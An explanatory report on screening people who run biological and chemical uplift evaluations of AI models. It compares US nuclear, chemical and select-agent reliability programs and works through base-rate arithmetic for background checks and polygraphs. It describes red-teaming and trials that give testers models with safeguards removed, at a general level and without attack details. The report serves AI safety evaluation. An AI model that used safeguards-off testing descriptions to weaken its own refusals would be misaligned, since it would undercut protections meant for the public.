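# Should evaluators of biological and chemical uplift face personnel reliability screening?

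## What are personnel reliability screening and uplift evaluation?

Personnel reliability screening means checking people before they get access to something dangerous and monitoring them afterwards. Nuclear and chemical weapons programs adopted it first, and some laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens followed. Uplift evaluation is much newer. AI developers, governments and research groups use it to test whether a model would make a person better at producing a biological or chemical weapon than a search engine would. Screening becomes relevant when an employer has to decide what it should find out about a biologist before giving them a set of sensitive questions and a safeguards-off model to put them to, meaning a model with its refusals or misuse filters removed or reduced for testing.

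*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how it tested its GPT-6.2 Astra model in 2026. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a "railfree" version and try to draw out non-public, sensitive information about biological threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. They found that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats, which was mildly reassuring. But whoever chose the experts had to trust them before anyone knew what the model would produce.

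Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that "trusted parties" need access to the model without safeguards, despite the risk, because tests would otherwise understate what the technology can do. In its 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, so it is now more important that the people given access can be trusted.

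The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, considered a similar problem for laboratory scientists. Its *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists the traits an institution would want: no felony convictions, no terrorist ties, no history of professional misconduct, emotional stability and sound judgment, a good attitude to safety and security rules, and no vulnerability to coercion. But the board found that some of these traits were extremely difficult to measure objectively, and that it was unclear whether they predict who is safe.

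### Insiders, vetting, monitoring and clearance

An insider is anyone who could misuse the access an institution has given them to materials, systems or information. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, and both of OpenAI's pandemic experts were insiders in this sense. Insider misuse is the deliberate theft, diversion, disclosure or harmful use of something the insider was trusted with. An evaluator who accidentally leaves a laptop on a train has made a security mistake, not committed insider misuse. NSABB describes two routes to misuse. A person with harmful intent may join a laboratory by posing as a legitimate researcher, or an honest researcher may be coerced into giving someone else access or expertise. Screening people before they join has some chance of stopping the first, but less chance of preventing coercion that begins years later.

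A personnel reliability program is a formal system of checks before access and monitoring afterwards, meant to keep unreliable people away from dangerous assets. Programs differ in what they include, from interviews with references to drug tests. Reliability programs are rarely the only safeguard. In the weapons programs where they began, they were used alongside physical security, safety rules and material inventories, which could still stop or detect an unreliable person whom the screening missed.

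Vetting, monitoring and clearance are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. One-time vetting is a check of a person's record as it stands on a particular day. The standard American example is the Security Risk Assessment, a federal database check for such things as criminal history and terrorist ties. A person must pass it before working unescorted with select agents, the biological agents and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law regulates. The employing institution may add a suitability assessment, in which it judges for itself whether the person should have access to the most dangerous agents.

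Continuing monitoring is meant to detect changes in a person after the initial screening. NSABB at first worried that someone who passed the Security Risk Assessment could become ineligible and go unnoticed until renewal, which in 2009 came only every five years. The board then learned that the FBI received automatic notice of arrests and had begun rechecking names roughly every six months. But much of what matters never reaches a database. Supervisors and colleagues are more likely to notice odd behavior, which NSABB expected would in most cases have a temporary personal cause, such as a bereavement or a divorce.

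A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. The investigation behind it covers finances, drug and alcohol use, personal conduct and foreign influence, and typically takes months. Some reliability programs include a clearance among their requirements, which is probably why people confuse the two. But virtually all select-agent research, though it involved dangerous materials, was unclassified when NSABB reviewed it, so most of the scientists doing it did not need a clearance. An AI company's sensitive test questions can also be dangerous without being classified. For an employer, a clearance and a background check are not interchangeable, and neither establishes who will notice if something changes after the check is done.

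### How evaluators measure uplift

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task when using an AI model, compared with other available sources. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that much information about biological weapons is already on the open web and in the scientific literature. A model that accurately repeats it is unlikely to change what anyone can do. If 30 in 100 people finish a task using a search engine, and 45 in 100 finish it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. If both groups finish at the same rate, there is no uplift. Developers tie safeguards to thresholds of this sort. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, for instance, defines "High" biological capability as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological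 harm.

An evaluator is anyone who designs, runs, attacks, grades or takes part in these tests. That covers a wide range of people because the tests differ a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts most of them into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives nearly the same list. Controlled studies can happen at a computer or in a laboratory, and it helps to treat the two separately for questions about access.

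A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions or tasks given to a model, whose answers are then scored. Software usually runs the test, so few people need to use the model. Company staff, academics and contractors write the questions and check the answers. Ackerman and colleagues worked at two outside firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. They broke a biological attack down into broad categories of activity, then elements, tasks, the queries an attacker might have, and the exact prompts to type. They wanted prompts whose answers an ordinary search would not turn up. A set that meets that standard is, almost by design, one its owner would want to keep secure. Academics can also contribute material without using the model, as when seven of them supplied 21 unpublished experimental results for an exploratory OpenAI test that Turner describes.

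Red-teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary would. A person probes the model, reads the reply and adjusts their approach, and automation has not yet removed the need for human testers. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), leading developers use both in-house and external specialists for this. Government testers also take part. One of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model, lists red-teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among its biological evaluations. Red-teaming is good at finding dangerous answers, but it usually can't show uplift because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes, the exercises rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could do using conventional tools. Developers still rely on it heavily. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment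 of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's judgment about chemical and biological risk rested on red-teaming by experts and non-experts.

In controlled studies, researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that benchmarks and red-teaming cannot support causal claims about how a model changes human performance, because they do not randomize human participants. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the assisted group used Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 participants, contracted through Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded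 the plans. The participants with access to Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with the internet alone.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, which invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 non-expert participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with a pre-release model from the start, a second had only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. This let the researchers separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Specialists graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had contributed. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both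 for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. The researchers vetted registrants by hand, but the vetting they report checked whether people met the study's entry criteria, mainly whether they knew too little or too much science to count as non-experts, rather than whether they posed a risk of insider misuse.

How much AI helps novices depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 self-described biology novices computer-based problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Of the 57, 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and the other ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times more accurate than with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

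Laboratory studies test whether AI models improve people's performance in hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates, to work on basic virology techniques for eight weeks in a moderate-containment laboratory, using a harmless stand-in. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, turned off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group, so there was no sign of uplift on the main measure. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit, about 1.4-fold, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

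That result is already becoming outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original coding counted 56 AI-assisted participants as having requested the right materials, but only 29 had used the right components with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Much of the failure came from bad advice that 2026 models no longer give, so future trials may well find more uplift.

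These studies also show that insiders can include novices as well as specialists like the biologist in the opening example. The trial at Active Site gave models without safety classifiers to 77 people, mostly students, selected mainly because they had almost no laboratory experience. Their access was narrower than a specialist's, since they could use the models only on study devices during study hours. Anyone writing a screening rule for "evaluators" has to decide whether it covers these participants too.

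### Does screening work, and at what?

Arguments about screening mix three claims that need different evidence. One is that the checks can identify dangerous people. Testing this claim requires comparing screening results with what people later did. NSABB found little evidence that assessments beyond the existing database and institutional checks would identify an insider who posed a threat. It also found no objective criteria for judging reliability from the results of those assessments.

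A screening program that identifies nobody may still reduce misuse. A person with bad intentions may never apply because they know a check is coming, and a colleague who knows whom to tell may speak up early. Measuring the program's effect would require comparing misuse with and without it, whatever the mechanism. In NSABB's figures, fewer than 1% of applicants for the Security Risk Assessment fell into a restricted or prohibited category. The board inferred that institutions were weeding out unsuitable people beforehand, or that the prospect of the check was deterring them. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that very few such people wanted the job in the first place, and a low rejection rate is consistent with all three.

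Screening can also correctly identify someone who poses a risk without preventing misuse. NSABB noted that most select agents can be found in nature, so someone turned away from a laboratory may still obtain the same pathogen there. Similarly, someone refused access to a model with its safeguards off may have other sources of help. As with uplift, what matters is how much difference access makes. Screening might even raise the insider risk, since NSABB worried that onerous measures could isolate researchers from their peers.

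A screening program's benefit should also exceed its cost. Suppose a program cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic misuse from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and that the catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage. The program is worth about $1 million a year, so an employer should want it at $500,000 and refuse it at $2 million. If the damage would be $100 billion, the program is worth ten times as much. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, particularly for the change in probability. Screening also has drawbacks besides its expense. NSABB recommended against a mandatory national program partly because it expected talented young researchers, who have other options, to choose fields with fewer rules, weakening the work that protects the public from disease. That was a forecast about how scientists would behave, and it needs to meet the same standard of evidence that the board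 applied to the screening tests.

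## How do nuclear, chemical and biological facilities screen their people?

The United States has no single system for screening people with access to weapons and dangerous materials. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Army run separate personnel reliability programs, and the nuclear programs are the most demanding. Civilian laboratories that hold select agents follow lighter rules, most of them introduced after the 2001 anthrax letters. Private chemical plants could use a federal terrorism check until 2023.

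### The Defense Department's nuclear program

The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the rules for military nuclear work and applies to service members, civilian employees and contractors. In July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, still listed the 2015 manual, with amendments from 2022, as current in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

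A person's job determines whether they need screening. Bomber pilots, missile crews and the technicians who modify weapons hold "critical" positions, because they have both access and the technical knowledge to cause damage or an unauthorized launch. Crane operators who move weapons, and many guards, hold "controlled" positions, because they have access but not that knowledge. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification. The department wants as few of these positions as the mission allows, and commanders must review the list every year.

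Before someone starts, the government must have investigated their background and found them eligible for a clearance, normally within the past five years. Critical positions require Top Secret eligibility, and controlled positions require Secret. The person takes a drug test, and medical staff review their health records. An officer known as the certifying official reviews their personnel file and interviews them face to face. People in certain command-and-control jobs also face random polygraph examinations.

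The certifying official then decides, using what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment." Doctors determine which medical facts are relevant but only advise on the decision. They can also protect some of a patient's privacy. For example, if a victim of sexual assault reported it confidentially, the doctor can tell the official that the person should come off nuclear duties without revealing why.

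If the investigation is still under way, the certifying official may grant interim certification to someone with an older or lower-level clearance. Two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team, so at least one member of every pair has been through the full process.

Approval lasts as long as the person stays in the position. Members undergo a new background investigation every five years, but most of the monitoring is meant to come from the people around them. The certifying official must observe members often, and members must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. For members who spend long periods out of sight, such as reservists, the certifying official must use other methods as well, such as extra interviews, credit checks or a call to the person's civilian employer.

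When a problem comes up, the certifying official can suspend the person for up to three months, and can extend the suspension in three-month steps to a total of one year. For permanent removal, called decertification, the certifying official has 15 working days to give the person written reasons. A more senior reviewing official then examines the case and may ask the person for an explanation. The manual leaves the military services to write their own due process procedures and doesn't itself provide for a hearing before a judge. A decertified person can return only if the original problem no longer exists, the head of their service or agency approves, and they go through the initial screening again.

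### The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy is responsible for building and maintaining nuclear weapons. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging two older screening programs into one, and the department published the combined rules in 2004. The current version is in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Human Reliability Program*.

It covers people with access to the most strictly protected category of nuclear material, and people who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives. It also covers anyone with access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect nuclear shipments, so a person can need certification even if they never go near the material. Site managers can nominate other sensitive positions, but they must first consider whether physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary and, if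 so, introduce those controls where practicable.

Everyone in the program needs a "Q" clearance, the department's highest level, and goes through four reviews every year:

- The supervisor reports any concerns about the person's behavior, from safety violations and recurring money problems to moodiness.
- A doctor and a psychologist assess the person's health. The psychologist interviews them every year and gives them a written psychological test on entry and every third year.
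- A management official considers those results together with random drug and alcohol tests, which happen at least once every 12 months. Someone who doesn't appear within two hours of the call has refused the test.
- A security specialist reviews the person's security file.

Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

Monitoring continues between the annual reviews. People in the program must immediately tell the site's medical staff about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff before returning to normal duties. Supervisors send people home for 24 hours if their alcohol reading is 0.02 percent or higher, a quarter of the usual American limit for driving.

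The senior federal manager at the site, or a delegate, decides whether to certify an applicant, and certification lasts no more than 12 months. A clearance doesn't guarantee certification, because the manager can refuse it over a concern that security officials have already resolved in the applicant's favor. The manager must decide any doubtful case against the applicant.

Suppose a supervisor learns that a technician has repeatedly failed to pay debts and has started to ignore safety procedures. If the supervisor reasonably believes that the technician is unreliable, they must take the technician off sensitive duties at once, block access to the nuclear material areas and tell the management official within 24 hours. The technician receives written notice within five business days. The removal is a precaution, not a finding that the technician is unfit, and it isn't in itself a reason to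 cut their pay.

The management official then investigates and either reinstates the technician or refers the case to the site manager. The site manager can reinstate the technician, require steps such as treatment, or revoke the certification. After a revocation, the technician has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing.

At the hearing, an administrative judge from the Energy Department listens to both sides. The technician can bring a lawyer, at their own expense, and can call and cross-examine witnesses. To win, they have to show that the revocation was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge may not consider evidence that the technician has reformed since the manager's decision. Either side can ask for a further review by one of the department's Under Secretaries, whose decision is final. This is a much fuller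 appeal than the Defense Department's manual offers, but the rules still favor the institution at each step.

In May, the Department of Energy published *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made the regulations behind the program lapse after five years unless the department extended them. The department then withdrew the rule and decided to put a virtually identical proposal through the usual public comment process, according to a law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). In July 2026, the regulations were still in force and had no expiry date.

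### The Army's chemical and biological programs

The Army screens personnel as one part of "surety," its term for the combination of safety, security and reliability measures around its most dangerous materials. *Personnel Reliability Program*, a 2011 overview by Edwin, an official at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, explains that the Army first wrote surety rules for chemical weapons, then for nuclear weapons, and after 2001 for biological agents. All three programs are meant to ensure that everyone who works with these materials meets the highest standards of reliability. The overview gives working details only for the biological program, and the Army may have changed some of them since.

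The biological program closely resembles the Defense Department's nuclear one. It covers people with access to the Army's select agents. They need a favorable background investigation, a medical evaluation and a drug test, and a certifying official decides whether to admit them. The laboratory's commander or director, as reviewing official, can overturn an approval if the process was unfair, inconsistent or inaccurate. Foreign nationals can join unless they are in the country illegally, or are from a state that supports terrorism and are not permanent residents.

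Medical standards cover more than trustworthiness. A person may have to stop work because a health condition puts them at greater risk from exposure to a pathogen, or because they can't wear the protective equipment. These rules protect the worker and have little to do with insider misuse. Removals from a reliability program are therefore hard to interpret, since a scientist removed for medical reasons may never have posed a security risk.

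After admission, monitoring depends on self-reporting, reports from colleagues and supervisors, periodic drug tests and repeat background investigations. The certifying official can restrict or suspend someone temporarily, or disqualify them for longer, and the reviewing official examines every disqualification. Disqualification doesn't count as discipline, so a scientist can lose access to dangerous agents without necessarily losing their job. A disqualified person can apply to return once the cause is gone. Someone who abused alcohol must first complete a year of aftercare, while someone who abused drugs can return only in extraordinary circumstances.

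### Private chemical sites

Private companies hold many of the country's dangerous chemicals, and their employees never went through anything like the Army's screening. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the program they had instead, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The Department of Homeland Security set up the program in 2007, and by 2023 about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk under it, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of chemicals they held.

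High-risk sites had to run background checks on employees, and on visitors who entered restricted areas without an escort. The companies could not check for terrorist ties because only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. So in 2015 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, began offering four ways to meet the requirement. A company could send names and dates of birth directly to CISA, or rely on vetting that another Homeland Security program had already done. It could also verify a transport worker's identity card electronically, or visually inspect a badge from a federal program that regularly checks its members for terrorist ties.

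This was a much narrower check than a personnel reliability program. It could identify someone already on the watchlist, but it did not assess whether a person was drinking heavily or behaving erratically. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the check and was continuously vetting about 500,000 people when it ended.

The program's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). As of September 2026, Congress had not restored it. Site owners now decide what security they need, and CISA can no longer inspect them under the program. Its inspectors had previously found missing or incomplete background checks, among other problems.

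GAO recommended that CISA offer watchlist checks to companies that want them, and seek new legal authority if necessary. Homeland Security did not agree, even though CISA officials told GAO that the lack of these checks created a significant risk of an insider attack. In May 2026, the officials were still exploring whether CISA's existing powers would allow some form of vetting. For now, a chemical company can check an applicant's references, but no CISA program lets it find out whether the applicant is on the terrorist watchlist.

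### Civilian laboratories and select agents

Controls on select agents became much stricter after the anthrax letters. The USA PATRIOT Act barred a class of "restricted persons" from access to them, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act added grounds for denial related to terrorism and espionage. According to NSABB, the changes also require every institution that possesses, uses or transports select agents to register with the government, keep inventories, train its staff and meet security requirements, with civil and criminal penalties for violations.

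In 2008 the FBI concluded that an Army laboratory employee had sent the anthrax letters, and officials began to consider whether civilian scientists should face screening closer to the military's. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against a national reliability program. It also objected that the same stringent controls applied to agents with very different risks, and recommended shortening the list of select agents or dividing it into levels. The government now applies its strictest rules to a group of select agents called Tier 1.

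The Security Risk Assessment applies to anyone who needs access to a select agent, whether or not the agent is in Tier 1. The FBI conducts it in coordination with the federal program that regulates select agents, using an application form and government databases. *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a study by the US National Research Council, found these databases comparable to those used for most other federal screening. But the assessment included no drug test or credit check, and the council called the lack of a financial check an obvious omission.

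As the council set out the law in 2009, a person fails if any of these is true:

- They are under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or have a conviction for one.
- They are a fugitive from justice.
- They unlawfully use a controlled substance.
- They are in the United States illegally.
- They are a foreign national from a country that has repeatedly supported international terrorism, and are not a lawful permanent resident.
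- They have a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces.
- An authority has formally judged them to be a "mental defective," the law's term, or has committed them to a mental institution.
- A federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of a federal terrorism crime, of knowing involvement with an organization that engages in terrorism or intentional violent crime, or of being an agent of a foreign power.

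The mental-health rule doesn't bar people simply for having depression or bipolar disorder, seeking treatment, or having once gone into hospital voluntarily. The council found that many scientists had misunderstood this, and it suggested clarifying the rule on the application form. It also noted that permanently barring someone who had recovered from a severe disorder went against much current medical thinking.

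In 2009, an approval lasted five years, but the FBI rechecked people more often than that, according to NSABB. Rejected applicants can appeal, and some appeals have succeeded.

People who work with Tier 1 agents also need a suitability assessment from their employer. *Personnel Reliability*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the assessment is ongoing and that the institution must also monitor staff, report concerns and coordinate with its security and safety officials. The government publishes guidance on how to do this.

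Some institutions, including federal laboratories, go much further and run full reliability programs for Tier 1 work. These may include polygraphs, psychological tests and a review of complete medical records. Scientists who study the same pathogen can therefore face very different scrutiny depending on their employer. ASPR describes no federal appeal against a suitability decision, so a scientist who disagrees would presumably have to use the employer's own procedures.

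| Program | Main checks | Who decides | How long approval lasts | Challenge to removal or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department nuclear program | Clearance, medical records, interview, drug test | Certifying official | While in the position; new investigation every 5 years | Review by a more senior official |
| Energy Department Human Reliability Program | Clearance, yearly medical and psychological review, random drug and alcohol tests | Site manager or delegate | Up to 12 months | Reconsideration, or a hearing and then an Under Secretary |
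| Army biological program (2011) | Background investigation, medical evaluation, drug tests | Certifying official | Subject to periodic reinvestigation | Review by commander or director |
| Security Risk Assessment | Application form and federal databases | Federal government | 5 years in 2009 | Appeal to the government |
| Tier 1 suitability assessment | Varies by institution | Employing institution | Subject to ongoing assessment | Probably the employer's procedures |

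### Fixed disqualifiers and case-by-case judgment

The Security Risk Assessment checks applicants against a fixed list of disqualifying grounds. A conviction for a serious crime disqualifies an applicant, regardless of how long ago it happened or what they have done since. Most of the grounds are matters of record, so two applicants with the same history should get the same result. The exceptions are the terrorism and espionage grounds, which require only reasonable suspicion, so someone in a federal agency has to judge whether the suspicion is reasonable.

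Security clearances depend much more on judgment. According to the National Research Council, many agencies don't automatically reject applicants who admit to past drug use, because experimentation is so common among young adults, though these applicants can expect more questions. The Defense Department's nuclear manual also allows for judgment on most concerns. Unpaid debts count against a person, for instance, but the certifying official can give them less weight if they resulted from a divorce, a lost job or a medical emergency.

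In practice, the programs mix fixed rules with judgment. Federal law in 2009 barred current users of illegal drugs from holding a clearance, with no exceptions. The nuclear manual also has mandatory grounds for removal, such as drug trafficking and the loss of a security clearance. But one of its mandatory grounds, the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person, is a matter of judgment.

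Whether someone passes screening can depend more on which rules apply than on their history. Take a scientist who used LSD once at the age of 20, never had a flashback or an arrest, and applies for a job at 30. The Defense Department's nuclear program would reject them, because it excludes anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The Energy Department would consider them, since its bar on hallucinogens lasts five years. The Army's biological program, as Edwin described it, disqualified people for drug abuse within the previous five years, so this scientist would not face an automatic bar. They would also pass the drug part of the Security Risk Assessment, which excludes only current users and people with serious convictions. It's hard to believe that the same drug use makes a person dangerous around a missile but not around a pathogen, so the differences probably reflect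 each agency's caution more than evidence about who misuses access.

The two programs also treat mental health differently. A researcher who takes medication for depression can pass the Security Risk Assessment without difficulty. In the Human Reliability Program, they would have to report the treatment immediately, and medical staff would consider whether to recommend temporarily removing them from sensitive duties. The reporting requirement makes the institution more likely to notice a serious problem, but it also gives people a reason to avoid treatment or hide it.

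A fixed list is quick and predictable and leaves less room for an official's prejudices, but it misses anything that hasn't reached an official record. Case-by-case judgment can take account of heavy drinking or a sudden change in behavior, but the result depends on who is judging. On appeal, someone who failed a fixed test can try to show that the record is wrong, while someone who has lost an official's trust has to argue with an opinion. In the Human Reliability Program, the judge must resolve any remaining doubt against the person appealing.

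### Why biology fits the nuclear model poorly

Nuclear programs protect weapons-grade material, which is available in very few places, so guarding those sites and screening their staff covers most of the ways someone could obtain it. But most select agents also occur in nature, and screening can't close off that source. Smallpox is an exception because the virus no longer circulates and officially exists at only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia.

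Screening laboratory staff can still be worthwhile when a pathogen exists in nature. An outsider may not easily find, identify and work with the pathogen, and a laboratory gives insiders known strains, good equipment and skilled colleagues. But this screening offers less protection than screening people who work with a material that is available almost nowhere else.

Living agents are also much harder to count. Nuclear and chemical materials come in fixed amounts, so their rules can rely on quantity. The Energy Department's program covers access to a particular category of nuclear material, defined partly by quantity, and the chemical standards identified high-risk sites mainly by the amount and concentration of what they held. If someone removes material, the inventory should eventually show a shortage. But most select agents are organisms that a person can grow into a large quantity from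 a very small sample. A laboratory might lose a tiny amount without any noticeable change in its stock, and the amount on the shelf is a poor guide to how much someone could produce later. Toxins don't reproduce, so rules based on quantity suit them somewhat better.

Inventories work less well in biology, so institutions there depend more on judging people correctly. But intensive screening is also difficult to introduce in the field.

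The original reliability programs covered federal weapons work that was secret from the start, and the people doing it were used to strict security. Much of the unclassified research on select agents happens at universities, where scientists exchange materials and work with colleagues abroad. NSABB pointed out that some of this research was well established before the government listed the pathogens. The rules therefore applied to scientists who had never agreed to do secret work.

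The military model also depends on someone having the authority and opportunity to watch people closely. A certifying official in the nuclear program can examine a person's medical, police and credit records, talk to their supervisors and take them off duty the same day. A professor who runs a university laboratory may know a graduate student's work well but have no right to see those records. The student may also spend part of the year at another institution, where the professor would know little about their behavior.

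## Can background checks and tests pick out a rare insider?

Dangerous insiders are so rare that even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly harmless people. A university would have this problem even if it could see every record and order every test.

Three numbers determine how well a screen performs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people whom it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people whom it flags by mistake. The base rate is the share of the whole group who are dangerous. An employer mainly wants to know the chance that someone who fails the test is really dangerous, and this depends on all three. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, the chance is:

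s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s × b is the share of the group who are dangerous and fail, and the part in brackets is the share who fail for any reason. A footnote in the National Research Council's 2009 study uses "false positive" in the opposite sense, to mean a deceptive person who passes, which is usually called a false negative.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses an example to show how much the base rate matters. In it, 10,000 government employees take a polygraph test, and 10 of them are spies. The agency can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

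At a sensitive setting, 8 of the 10 spies fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, or 16% of the loyal staff. Only about 1 in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy. At a strict setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that would be classified correctly by passing everyone without a test.

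Passing doesn't prove much either. Before the test, any given employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing at the sensitive setting lowers that to about 1 in 4,200, which is a real improvement, but passing at the strict setting lowers it only to about 1 in 1,250.

The example favors the polygraph by assuming an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (At 0.90, a randomly chosen liar would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times in ten. This is not the same as the test being right 90% of the time.) The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in the laboratory data it collected, and it thought that accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower than in tests about specific incidents.

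The table applies the same error rates to a hypothetical pool of 500 AI evaluators. It uses two invented base rates because nobody knows how many evaluators would deliberately misuse their access.

| Group | Setting | Dangerous people | Caught | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 1 in 1,000 dangerous | Sensitive | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
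| | Strict | 10 | 2 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |
| 500 evaluators, 1 in 10,000 dangerous | Sensitive | 0.05 | 0.04 | 80 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| | Strict | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| 500 evaluators, 1 in 100 dangerous | Sensitive | 5 | 4 | 79 | About 1 in 21 |
| | Strict | 5 | 1 | 2 | About 1 in 3 |

If 1 evaluator in 10,000 is dangerous, there is a 95% chance that the pool contains no dangerous person. The sensitive screen would still flag about 80 people. An employer would have to screen 25 such pools and flag about 2,000 harmless people to expect to catch one dangerous person.

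At a base rate of 1 in 100, the same test looks much more useful. The sensitive setting catches four of the five dangerous people, and the strict setting flags about three people, one of whom is dangerous. An employer might see a base rate like this if it tested only people who had already given serious cause for concern, or looked for something more common than weapons misuse, such as leaking confidential documents.

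A better test would help, but the improvement would have to be very large. If 1 in 10,000 people is dangerous, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.008%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the people flagged to be dangerous.

This arithmetic also assumes that someone has measured the test against the right outcome. Researchers usually have to study something that happens often enough to count, such as lying about a mock crime or stealing from an employer. The results may or may not apply to weapons misuse, depending on the test.

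### Criminal, watchlist and credit checks

Criminal checks flag few people. The National Research Council reported in 2009 that the Security Risk Assessment had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or about 0.6%. At that rate, an employer screening 500 evaluators would have about three rejected.

We can't tell from this low number, or from NSABB's similar figure, whether the check works. A past conviction may well help predict someone's future conduct, but the council offered no evidence linking convictions to the misuse of pathogens.

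Roughly one rejection in nine seems to have been based on an incorrect record. Of 58 people who appealed, 22 won, and at the time an appeal could succeed only by correcting a factual error. The council recommended keeping the check but letting people also appeal on the basis of circumstances, such as how long ago an offense took place.

A terrorist watchlist check addresses what employers fear more directly than a check for general bad conduct, because it screens for suspected terrorists. But the council noted that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening.

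A credit check looks for poor judgment with money and for debts that could make someone open to bribery. Research on spies gives some support to the concern about debt, though less than it once did, because money has become a less common motive. Deciding who fails is hard in practice because many young scientists have large student loans and low salaries, and a researcher who has just arrived from abroad may have no credit history. The council concluded that there was no meaningful threshold for an automatic check. It thought financial information would be more useful after hiring, when a manager might notice sudden, unexplained wealth.

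NSABB had a similar difficulty with coercion. Someone might use large debts, an affair or numerous foreign contacts to pressure a scientist, but even together these don't show that the scientist would give in.

### Drug tests and polygraphs

A drug test can show that someone has recently used an illegal drug, but it is harder to infer a risk of insider misuse from that result. The National Research Council found too little information to say that routine or random testing would significantly reduce the insider threat. It still thought that drug use was informative about a person's judgment, and suggested that the government could consider mandatory tests for people working with the most dangerous agents. That is a reasonable safety argument, since someone who is high could make a dangerous mistake with a lethal virus, but it isn't evidence that the test would find a thief or a terrorist.

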